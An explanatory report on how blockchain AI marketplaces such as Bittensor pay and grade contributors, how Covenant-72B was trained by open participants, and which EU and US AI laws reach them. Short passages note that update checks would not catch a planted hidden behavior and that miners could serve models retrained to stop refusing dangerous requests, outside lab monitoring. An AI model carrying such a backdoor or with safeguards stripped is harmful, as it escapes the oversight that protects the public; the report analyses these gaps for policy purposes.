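# Oversight problems posed by blockchain-based decentralized AI marketplaces

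## What is a blockchain-based AI marketplace, and how does it work?

A blockchain-based AI marketplace, or decentralized AI marketplace, is a network where people trade AI models, computing power or the services of AI agents for tokens, under rules stored on a blockchain. Many of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the software's rules can take part without approval or an identity check. The largest by token value is Bittensor, whose token, TAO, had a total value of about $2.2 billion in November 2026.

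Supporters offer such networks as a remedy for the concentration of AI in a few companies. In *SoK*, Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) list the usual complaints about centralized AI: single points of failure, bias, privacy risks and limits on growth. Several of them work at FLock.io, which builds one of these networks. The networks are difficult to supervise, though, because regulators are used to finding a firm behind a service, and these networks, by their own description, have none.

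### The building blocks

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share. The computers group transactions into blocks, link each block cryptographically to the one before it, and follow a shared procedure to agree on the next block, so that no single party can secretly rewrite the record. A token is a tradable unit on that ledger. Whoever holds the secret key to an account can spend its tokens, and opening an account requires only a key, not a name. A multisig is an account whose transactions require signatures from a set number of key-holders, such as two of three.

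A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written when somebody calls it. Some contracts let the holder of a particular key replace the code later. A contract whose code nobody can replace is called immutable. Staking means locking up tokens to gain a role, voting weight or income in a network. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions by token vote and carries them out through smart contracts. Votes are usually weighted by the number of tokens each member holds, so one large holder can outvote many small ones.

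*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes blockchains among "trusted computers", systems whose users can check that a program did what it was supposed to do. The paper notes that a blockchain does not keep its contents confidential by default, and that such systems can show that a program fetched its data from a particular source but not that the data are correct. Because of this second limit, an AI marketplace's ledger can prove that a payment took place but not that the answer was good, so someone outside the blockchain has to judge the answers.

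### Three kinds of market

The simplest kind of marketplace sells computing power. On Akash and io.net, which Lui and colleagues both classify as compute, owners of servers and graphics processors rent them to people who need to run or train models. Buyers can count the processors they receive and the hours they have them for.

The second kind, which includes Bittensor and SingularityNET, sells models and AI services. The buyer wants an answer, a forecast or a trained model, and quality is much harder to measure. The third kind, such as Olas and Virtuals, deals in agents. These are programs that carry out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf. Crypto suits agents because, as Allen and colleagues mention, it allows accounts and transfers without registration or identification, whereas ordinary finance is designed for human owners.

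The category is loosely defined, and a Bittensor market can sell storage or predictions as easily as text. The word "decentralized" is defined even more loosely. Lui and colleagues propose five measures of it, covering data, computing architecture, ownership of models, incentives and governance, but accept a system as decentralized AI if it meets "some or all" of them. A network could therefore qualify because a formula pays its contributors, even if one company runs everything else. Allen and colleagues say more bluntly that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". The label is weak evidence of who controls a network, so it makes more sense to look at how the particular network runs.

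### One request, from prompt to payment

Bittensor consists of a blockchain and a set of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, owner, scoring rules and token. The subnet tokens are called alpha. According to *The network*, a page of Bittensor's official documentation, the chain records who participates, measures agreement about who is doing good work, and issues tokens accordingly. Participants do the work off the chain, on their own machines.

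Each subnet has an owner, the account that registered it. The owner writes the "incentive mechanism," Bittensor's term for a program outside the blockchain that sets what the workers must do and how the graders should test them. The easiest example to follow is the text-prompting subnet in Bittensor's older developer documentation.

The workers on Bittensor are called miners, a term borrowed from Bitcoin. A miner joins by paying a registration fee and taking one of the subnet's places, 256 by default. If the subnet is full, the newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose protection period has ended. The graders are called validators, a word that on most other blockchains means the parties who confirm transactions. A Bittensor validator needs a permit, and permits go to the accounts with the most stake behind them, up to 128 per subnet by default. Stake includes the subnet's own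 alpha, counted in full, and TAO staked on the network as a whole, counted at 18% of its amount. Token holders who do not want to grade can put their stake behind a validator and take a share of its income.

A validator sends a prompt to the miners. Each miner runs some model and sends back a completion. The validator grades the completions by the subnet's rules, converts the grades into numerical weights, and posts them to the chain. By default, the chain combines all the validators' weights every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, and pays everyone at once. The subnet's owner can extend that interval to seven days.

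The ledger records which accounts scored which miners and what each one earned, but not the prompts or the answers. A regulator who read all of it therefore could not tell what any model wrote or for whom.

### Who gets what

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, give the split of each subnet's new tokens as 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. That split was fixed during the period they studied, which ended in February 2025, but it is now only a default. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, each owner can change it as long as miners keep at least 33% and validators get no more than 50%. An owner can take nothing, except on subnets created through a lease, where the owner's share must be at least 18%, according to Bittensor's *owner_cut_enabled*. On a subnet that mints one alpha per block and keeps the default split, each 72-minute round distributes 360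 alpha, of which 64.8 go to the owner, 147.6 to the miners and 147.6 to the validators. Validators share their portion with the people who stake behind them, including holders of TAO on the wider network.

In practice miners get much less than 41%, because the chain withholds any miners' pay that validators direct to the subnet owner's own accounts. *The emission gate (spec 440)*, from Taostats, a site that publishes Bittensor's chain data, reports that on 27 July 2026 all miners' pay was withheld in 35 of the 128 subnets and some was withheld in another 32. The average share withheld across the network was about 43%. If every subnet had kept the default split, miners would have received roughly 23% of a typical subnet's new tokens.

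The amount of new TAO a subnet attracts depends on the average price of its alpha over time, with a reduction for withheld pay. Since July 2026, another formula has shifted TAO from subnets in less demand to those in most demand. Demand here means demand for the subnet's token, so a subnet with many speculators and no customers would do well under this formula. In the snapshot from Taostats, subnets that together had about 38% of demand collected about 10% of the new TAO, while Chutes alone took almost 17%.

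### How the chain turns scores into pay

A blockchain cannot measure the quality of an answer, so the marketplace has to rely on validators' scores. Validators are tempted to give top scores to miners that they or their friends run. Storage networks can require cryptographic proof that a file is still stored, but no comparable proof exists for the quality of a paragraph. To limit favoritism, Bittensor uses a formula called Yuma Consensus, which lowers any score that is too high compared with the other validators' scores.

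Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the rule exactly. For each miner, the chain looks for the highest score *w* such that validators with at least a fraction κ (kappa) of the active stake gave that miner *w* or more. Kappa is normally one half. That value of *w* becomes a ceiling, and the chain lowers every score above the ceiling to meet it. It then multiplies each validator's score by that validator's share of the stake and adds up the results:

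R = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢ, ceiling)

where Sᵢ is the share of stake held by validator *i* and Wᵢ is the score that validator gave. The miner's share of the pay is its R divided by the sum of R over all miners in the subnet.

Suppose three validators hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the stake and score one miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Scores for that miner are capped at 0.3, because validators holding 55% of the stake gave it at least 0.3, while only 20% of the stake supports 0.9.

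| Share of stake | Score | Score after the cut | Weighted, before | Weighted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| Total | | | 0.375 | 0.255 |

The cut reduces the enthusiast's influence on the result by two thirds, and it also reduces the enthusiast's earnings. Validators earn through "bonds", which are claims on the rewards of the miners they rated well, and by default the chain calculates new bonds from the reduced scores. The enthusiast, the 20% validator, therefore gains about 24% of the new bonds in this miner instead of 48% (0.180 out of 0.375). Bonds also build up slowly, with each round counting for a tenth of the total by default, so a validator that spots a good miner early earns more than one that copies other validators' ratings later.

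This is a sensible design when cheats are in the minority. In a worked example in Bittensor's documentation, it restrains even the largest validator, which holds 40% of the stake. That validator gives its favourite miner 0.6, while the others give the same miner 0.2 and 0.1. The miner receives 26.1% of the miners' pay, compared with the 33.5% it would have received without the cut.

A validator with more than half the stake can lower any miner's score alone, and can raise one most of the way to the score it wants. Suppose a validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner 0.1, while all the others give it 0.8. No score above 0.1 has half the stake behind it, so the chain cuts the others' scores to 0.1, and the miner's result is 0.1. If the big validator had given a zero, the miner would have earned nothing, whatever the others thought of its work. If the big validator instead gives 0.8 and the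 others give 0.1, the ceiling is 0.8 and no scores are cut, but the low scores still count in the sum, and the result is 0.52. Because people buy stake, whoever has spent the most on a subnet's stake ultimately controls its quality control.

Bittensor's documentation emphasizes that Yuma Consensus "guarantees long-term network honesty" despite persistent attackers, but it also discloses that the guarantee assumes most of the stake is honest. Even with an honest majority, the guarantee depends on how much of the total score honest miners deserve. The developers simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest validators held 60% of the stake. To keep that share from eroding, honest miners had to deserve 60% of the total score when validators agreed closely on each miner, and 73% when validators' scores scattered by 40% around the average. Honest disagreement therefore makes dishonest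 scores harder to distinguish, and such disagreement would be expected when the product is prose or advice.

Wealth is arguably a reasonable proxy here, because large holders lose the most if the subnet's token falls in value and so have a motive to keep the work good. This argument holds only as far as the token's price reflects the quality of the work, and it does not address harms to people outside the network. For example, a subnet whose miners gave excellent instructions for something dangerous would score well under an incentive mechanism that rewarded excellent instructions.

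Lui and Sun tried to measure what the rule rewards in practice. They collected about 6.7 million daily records of accounts on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95 on most subnets, as expected, since the formula multiplies by stake. Miners' rewards also correlated with their own stake (0.50 to 0.80), but only weakly with the network's "trust" score for their work (0.10 to 0.30). Lui and Sun conclude that economic power drives earnings more than performance does.

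That conclusion is probably too strong for miners. The formula for a miner's pay does not include the miner's own stake, and successful miners who leave their earnings staked would produce the same correlation. The trust score measures how far validators agreed about a miner, which is a rough stand-in for quality. The data also predate a redesign of the network in February 2025, and both researchers work at FLock.io, a rival project. The formula itself is better evidence that money governs quality control. The researchers also found that in over half of the subnets fewer than 1% of accounts held enough stake for a majority, which gives that claim some support.

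A subnet's owner cannot change kappa. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, only "root governance" can, so somebody above the subnets has the authority to decide how large a majority must be.

### How big these markets are

*TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that TAO traded at $192.07 on 16 November 2026. The Block, a crypto news site, puts TAO's total market value at $2.23 billion at a price of $190.32 and ranks it 47th among cryptocurrencies. Fortune (2025) reported $2.7 billion the previous December, so the network lost value over a year when overall spending on AI rose sharply. The number of subnets, however, rose from 64 in Lui and Sun's data to 128 in July 2026.

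Neither figure measures the number of customers. The first reflects traders' opinions, and the second includes the 35 subnets that were paying their miners nothing. The chain does show the size of the subsidy. It issues about 3,600 new TAO a day, worth around $690,000 at the mid-November price, or some $250 million a year, whether or not anyone outside the network buys anything.

There is evidence of outside use for crypto-based AI as a group. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that this volume was 7.5 times the January level and that one provider, Venice, accounted for about 87 billion of the daily tokens. Tokens here are fragments of text, not coins. The article does not give a separate figure for Bittensor, and the volume of text processed does not measure revenue.

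OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers and that carried Venice's traffic, handled 137 trillion tokens in one week of early September, or nearly 20 trillion a day. The seven crypto providers together handled a little over 1% of that daily volume. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two counts cover different things and different months. But OpenRouter's volume had grown twentyfold since the start of the year, which suggests that the crypto providers were losing share even though they were growing quickly. Allen and colleagues similarly concluded in August 2026 that decentralized governance and infrastructure had yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI, and that the industry had mostly shown that decentralized training was feasible, without showing where it was cheaper.

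These are small markets, then, with real users and a large subsidy. They matter for oversight because of what their designers say about them.

### No operator, no off switch, no names

Bittensor's white paper, in a passage that Lui and Sun reproduce, compares the network to Bitcoin. It describes a censorship-resistant token on a decentralized blockchain that runs around the clock, and miners who "can exist globally and anonymously". If the description is accurate, each of these features would deprive regulators of something they depend on.

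If the network has no operator, because software divides the money and a weighted vote of strangers grades the work, there is nobody to license, inspect or fine. However, "root governance" can change kappa. If the network has no off switch, because many independent computers keep the ledger running, nobody can carry out an order to stop it. But Bittensor's documentation describes a setting that cuts a chosen subnet's share of new TAO to zero. If contributors have no names, nobody can bar a miner who sells something harmful from coming back the next day under another account. The documentation gives the white paper some support on this last point, because a Bittensor account is a pair of cryptographic keys and a person can make as many pairs as they like.

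## How capable is the AI that these networks train and sell?

How much the lack of an operator matters depends on what the networks can do. The best model they have trained so far is roughly level with what Meta released in 2023. They can also sell access to models that others trained, and the quality of those depends on what anyone can download.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centers are an attractive target for AI regulation because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Regulating AI through data centers becomes less effective when distant machines can train one model together. A large cloud company can spread a training run over several of its own sites, but regulators still have a single operator to deal with. Oversight is harder when many contributors pool their machines over the internet.

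### How strangers trained Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the best evidence of what a permissionless network can train. It is a language model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* how contributors trained it through Bittensor's Subnet 3 on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Several of these researchers work at Covenant AI, the company behind the run, so the paper is a developer's account of its own product. Outsiders can repeat the paper's tests because the company published the trained parameters.

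Contributors didn't need anyone's approval to join. An average of 16.9 had their work accepted in each round, with a cap of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Those numbers are small for a project meant to democratize AI, probably because the organizers expected each contributor to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. Lidin and colleagues call the figure of 70 a lower bound because they counted places on the subnet, and a place can pass from one contributor to another. But one person can also hold several places under different keys, so the true number of people could be lower.

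The main technical obstacle was bandwidth. In ordinary training, processors exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

Covenant's contributors exchanged far less. Each one trained a full copy of the model alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then worked out how far its parameters had moved. That difference was the contributor's update. The software divided the update into chunks of 4,096 numbers, kept only the 64 largest in each chunk, and stored each of those in 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. If a number normally takes 32 bits, a chunk shrinks like this:

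4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits → 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

That is about a 146-fold reduction, which matches the paper's figure. The contributor's machine saved what it left out and added most of it to the next round's update, so little was lost. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds a round, and the machines spent roughly 94.5% of their time computing.

Open admission also lets in people who want to be paid without doing useful work. To filter them out, a validator ran a program called Gauntlet, which measured how well the model predicted small samples of text before and after applying a contributor's update, and gave higher scores for bigger improvements. Testing everyone every round would have cost too much, so Gauntlet tested only a sample of contributors each time and kept a running rating of each one, similar to a chess rating.

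Because copying was the obvious way to cheat, Gauntlet assigned each contributor particular data and gave a negative score to any update that improved the model more on random text than on the assigned text. The software also rescaled the accepted updates so that no single huge one could dominate. On average, 24.4 contributors were submitting work at any step, and the work of about 7 of them was not used in the model.

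These checks protect the model's accuracy but are much weaker protection against sabotage, because an update that improved prediction could pass a test of prediction even if it also planted a hidden behavior.

### What the run took, and what it produced

A standard estimate of training effort multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The six comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many. For Covenant-72B:

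72 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.1 × 10¹² tokens = 7.92 × 10²²

6 × 7.92 × 10²² ≈ 4.75 × 10²³ operations

The settings in the paper also give a rough idea of the network's speed. In each round, each contributor took 30 steps and processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, or about 11.8 million tokens in total. With an average of 16.9 contributors, the network processed about 199 million tokens a round. The run therefore needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or around 80 days without interruptions, which means the network performed about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

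Epoch AI estimated the same network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ while the run was still under way. At that speed the run would have taken six days, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. Epoch AI also calculated that the network was about 300 times smaller than a frontier data center, but the lower figure makes it more than 4,000 times smaller.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centers. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, and the operation counts come from the formula above. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage.

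| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data center | Data center |
| Open to anyone | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
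| MMLU (%) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs far better than the other two internet-trained models, one of which did no better than guessing on MMLU. It also roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model, though its training used only a little over half as many operations. This doesn't show that internet training needs less computation, because the models learned from different data, and Lidin and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully controlled.

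Covenant AI then trained a chat version offline on another 14.8 billion tokens, so the open network did not produce the finished assistant. The chat version solved 26.3% of the problems on MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 10.7% for LLaMA-2's chat model and 19.1% for K2's. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, it scored 63.9%, while K2's chat model scored 79.0%. None of the 13 tests in that comparison measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

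Coordinating this training is impressive, and many engineers would have doubted it was possible a few years ago. But the resulting model performs only about as well as models from 2023, so regulators need not be very worried about it.

### Other runs, with and without a blockchain

In 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, divided the work differently for INTELLECT-2. It started with QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Scattered machines can generate these attempts without coordinating with each other. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model.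 Epoch AI's description doesn't mention a token or a blockchain. Because much of the model's ability came from QwQ-32B, the run is weaker evidence than Covenant-72B of what a network can build from scratch.

Prime Intellect went back to a conventional setup for its next model. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), its team reports training a 106-billion-parameter model on up to 512 Nvidia H200s, again starting from another developer's open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Epoch AI classes that run as centralized. The company could evidently drop decentralization when it wanted to train on a larger scale.

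Covenant-72B's developers said in March 2026 that it was the largest pre-training run of its kind. A run in July was much smaller but easier to join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes this run, in which 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the same formula, that took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, an eighteenth of Covenant's total. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run still achieved 63% of the efficiency of a data-center baseline.

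To train a model, Agora needs workers, which hold and compute parts of the model, and trainers, which pass data between the workers. Neither role requires a token or a blockchain, so a rule based on crypto tokens could fail to cover an open training run.

Agora also splits the model into seven slices and gives each worker only one. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That is true of the workers, but Pluralis, the company that built Agora, hosted the services that saved copies of the model during the run, so it could presumably have assembled the full weights. Pluralis also controlled entry to the run through a single service, the Authorizer, which admitted every participant. The run was still "permissionless" in the sense that the Authorizer checked participants' software rather than their identity.

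### The distance to the frontier

In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed they took more. Covenant-72B took about 1/210 of 10²⁶ operations. At the speed calculated above, its network would need about 47 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and even at Epoch AI's higher speed it would need three and a half years.

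The ratio of 210 is a rough guide. It overstates the gap for some Claude models, which took considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and understates it for any that took more. Operations are also a poor measure of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, the gap in ability between Covenant-72B and a current Claude model is much wider than the gap in operations.

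The networks may not be catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs had been growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years. But the average for decentralized runs is high partly because the early ones were tiny. Between INTELLECT-1, reported in December 2024, and Covenant-72B 15 months later, the largest run grew about eightfold, or roughly 5 times a year. At that rate, the networks would get no closer to the frontier. Two runs are thin evidence for a trend, but they give some reason to doubt that the faster rate still holds.

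Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the limit, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save it. It expects the difficulty to be gathering enough machines, and it used two earlier projects to judge how many a network might attract:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
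- Bitcoin's miners own equipment and facilities worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but were unlikely to reach frontier levels of computing power this decade. Part of any growth would be wasted, because the methods that save bandwidth work less well as more machines join. Epoch AI roughly extrapolated that a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as many operations to match a centralized one.

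Anthropic's disclosure makes this forecast less reassuring than it was when Epoch AI published it in December 2025. A network the size of Folding@home would come within a factor of five of 10²⁶ operations, before allowing for that waste. It would also pass 10²⁵ operations. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has proposed since June that regulation of large developers' models should start at that level.

The disclosure started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking large amounts of computing power, because unmonitored machines might soon be enough to do harm. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. If training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient,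 matching it would still take about 10²⁶ operations. His inputs are guesses, but he is asking the right question. By his numbers, the open networks are still far from matching it, though further efficiency gains would bring them closer even if they added no machines.

### Selling models that somebody else trained

Training over the internet is hard because the machines have to keep synchronizing a shared set of parameters. Answering a customer's prompt doesn't require this, since one server runs the model and sends back a few kilobytes of text.

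Hardware that would need decades to train a frontier-scale model could still serve a good one to a great many people. INTELLECT-3, which anyone can download, has 106 billion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they take up 212 gigabytes, which fits easily on one server of the kind Covenant's contributors had to provide. The model uses only 12 billion parameters per token, so generating a token takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. At a combined 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, Covenant's 135 or so processors could in theory generate about 250 billion tokens a day, slightly more than the 226 billion a day that seven crypto-based AI providers together processed in October 2026. In practice they would generate far less, because memory speed usually limits text generation.

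A marketplace can offer access to much better models than its contributors could train, because when a well-funded lab releases a stronger open-weight model, miners can download it and start selling access immediately. For these services, the relevant gap is between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, and Covenant-72B's scores don't measure it.

Because the weights are public, anyone with the skill and the money can already rent a server and run the same model, so a marketplace adds little risk in their case. It makes a bigger difference to people who have neither, or who do not want an account with a cloud company that knows who they are. A marketplace may also remove safeguards. A lab that offers its own model can watch for misuse and ban customers, but those controls do not come with the downloaded weights. A miner could also run a copy that somebody has retrained to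 stop refusing dangerous requests.

Chutes, one of Bittensor's most heavily subsidized subnets, sells access to models in this way. This section does not examine how many customers Chutes has or what harm, if any, people have done with models served on these networks, so the concern is based on what such services can supply. Limits based on training effort would not apply to a subnet that only serves other people's models, because it does no training.

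## Whom does AI law hold responsible, and does such a network have anyone in that role?

AI laws assign duties by role, chiefly to the company that develops and releases a model. Covenant AI, which organized the training run for Covenant-72B, is a strong candidate for that role, and EU law probably makes it the model's "provider". The US state laws on frontier AI do not apply to Covenant-72B because the model is too small.

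### What the laws require, and of whom

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from the systems built on them, such as chatbots. A model's provider is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system for non-private purposes. Most of a deployer's duties concern sensitive uses such as hiring, so the provider matters more for a network that trains general-purpose models. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties if they put a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept that rule.

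According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

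The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its guidelines (European Commission, 2025), it can request information, evaluate a model, and ask a provider to make a model safer or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are narrower. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. SB 53 also places some lighter duties on companies that train such a model but earn less. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

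### Which of these laws cover Covenant-72B?

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.75 × 10²³ operations. That puts it above one threshold and far below the rest.

| Category | Trigger | Covenant-72B's training effort |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | 4.75 times the trigger |
| EU: systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | About 1/21 of the trigger |
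| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | About 1/210 of the trigger for operations |

The first result is fairly safe. The estimate uses the European Commission's own formula for models of this type, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Covenant-72B would still meet the threshold if the true figure were 30% lower. The guidelines count only computation that directly changed the model's parameters, so they presumably exclude the updates that the run's filtering program rejected. Including them would raise the total by less than half, which is not enough to reach any other threshold.

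The threshold of 10²³ is only indicative. A model that does just one narrow thing can fall outside the category even if it exceeds the threshold, and an unusually versatile model can qualify below it. But some open training runs, such as those for INTELLECT-1 and Agora's model, fall short of the EU's lower threshold, so the question of a provider may never come up.

The systemic-risk threshold is also flexible. A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The power to designate is useful against a network that can train capable models with less computation. Covenant-72B is too weak to be designated.

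Covenant-72B is too small to be covered by the US state laws, and the same would be true if an ordinary start-up had trained it in a data center. The revenue test is harder to apply to a network, because a blockchain has no annual accounts. Even if a court treated all of Bittensor as a single developer and counted every newly issued TAO as revenue, the total would be about $250 million a year at November's price, half the laws' threshold. This total excludes the subnets' own tokens, whose market prices are a poor guide to what anyone could sell them for. A large enough network could therefore train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid most of the duties in these laws.

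A future run might pass 10²⁵ operations, and its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would. The AI Act's preamble justifies early notice on the ground that developers allocate their computing power well in advance. Covenant AI could not do that, because it depended on whichever participants joined. Lidin and colleagues report that participation was lower than the schedule assumed, so the team held the learning rate (the size of each correction to the model) flat for 13,500 steps and lengthened the run. But the team had a target number of training tokens, which together with the model's size determines the total computation. It could therefore have told a regulator whether the run would cross a threshold, though not when.

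### Who is the provider?

The case of **the company that designed the run** is very close to an example in the European Commission's guidelines. If different people or organizations develop a model for a consortium, and the consortium places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

Covenant AI appears to have done the work of a coordinator. According to Lidin and colleagues, the team chose the model's design, prepared and hosted the training data, and capped the number of contributors whose work went into each round. Late in the run, when progress stalled, the team reduced the weight of each round's combined update from 1 to 0.65. It then trained the chat version itself and published everything under the Covenant name.

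The company could argue that it merely released research, since the AI Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though the supply can be free. That argument looks weak for a company whose business was building Bittensor subnets, which pay their owners in tokens. The company also could not shift responsibility to Hugging Face, which hosts the model, because the guidelines treat whoever uploads a model as the provider, not the host. However, the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision, and the Commission calls for case-by-case assessment.

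Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, so if Covenant AI is its provider, it had to comply from the day of release.

Subnet 3's owner was apparently also Covenant AI, the company that published the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) refers to payments going to "Covenant's subnets" and reports that the company left Bittensor in April, a month after publishing the model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off those payments. Steeves denied it, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

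Covenant AI would remain the provider of Covenant-72B even if it left the network, because a company becomes a provider by releasing a model. For the same reason, whoever took over Subnet 3 would not become responsible for Covenant-72B. The definition's second branch, which covers those who have a model developed, could matter on a subnet where someone other than the owner designed the model. An owner who writes scoring rules under which strangers earn payment for producing a model, and then publishes the result, has had a model developed.

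Each accepted contributor supplied about 6% of the work in an average round. The contributors developed parts of the model in the ordinary sense of the word, but none of them released it under their own name. They resemble the individuals who work for the consortium in the Commission's example.

The Opentensor Foundation, a nonprofit that supported Bittensor's development, is a weaker candidate for the provider role than it first appears, because the blockchain carried the scores and payments, which puts the foundation closer to a hosting service than a developer. It has a closer link to the training through Steeves, who is listed in Lidin and colleagues' references as a co-author of the 2025 paper that introduced Gauntlet, the program that filtered contributors' updates. But helping to invent a training tool does not make someone the provider of every model that others train with it.

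A person who downloads Covenant-72B and builds a chatbot on it may be the provider or deployer of the chatbot, but that does not make them the provider of the model. Someone who retrains the model becomes its provider only if they change it significantly. The European Commission's rough threshold is a third of the original training compute, which for Covenant-72B means training on about 370 billion more tokens. Even then, the new provider has to document only the modification.

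The one-third limit is very generous. Covenant AI's chat training took only 1.3% as much computation as the main run, so another developer could redo all of it, leave out any training to refuse dangerous requests, and stay far below a third. For an open-weight model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. At the speed estimated for Covenant's network, contributors could retrain such a model for a year and a half before anyone passed the limit. The Commission says few modifications may meet the test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. For now, a marketplace can change how a strong model behaves without anyone there becoming its provider.

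Under the guidelines, a designer can also shift the provider role to someone else. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, the provider is whoever builds the model into a system and offers it in the EU. A network's designers could add such an exclusion and leave the duties with miners whom regulators know only by their keys. Covenant AI chose the Apache license, a standard open-source license with no such exclusion.

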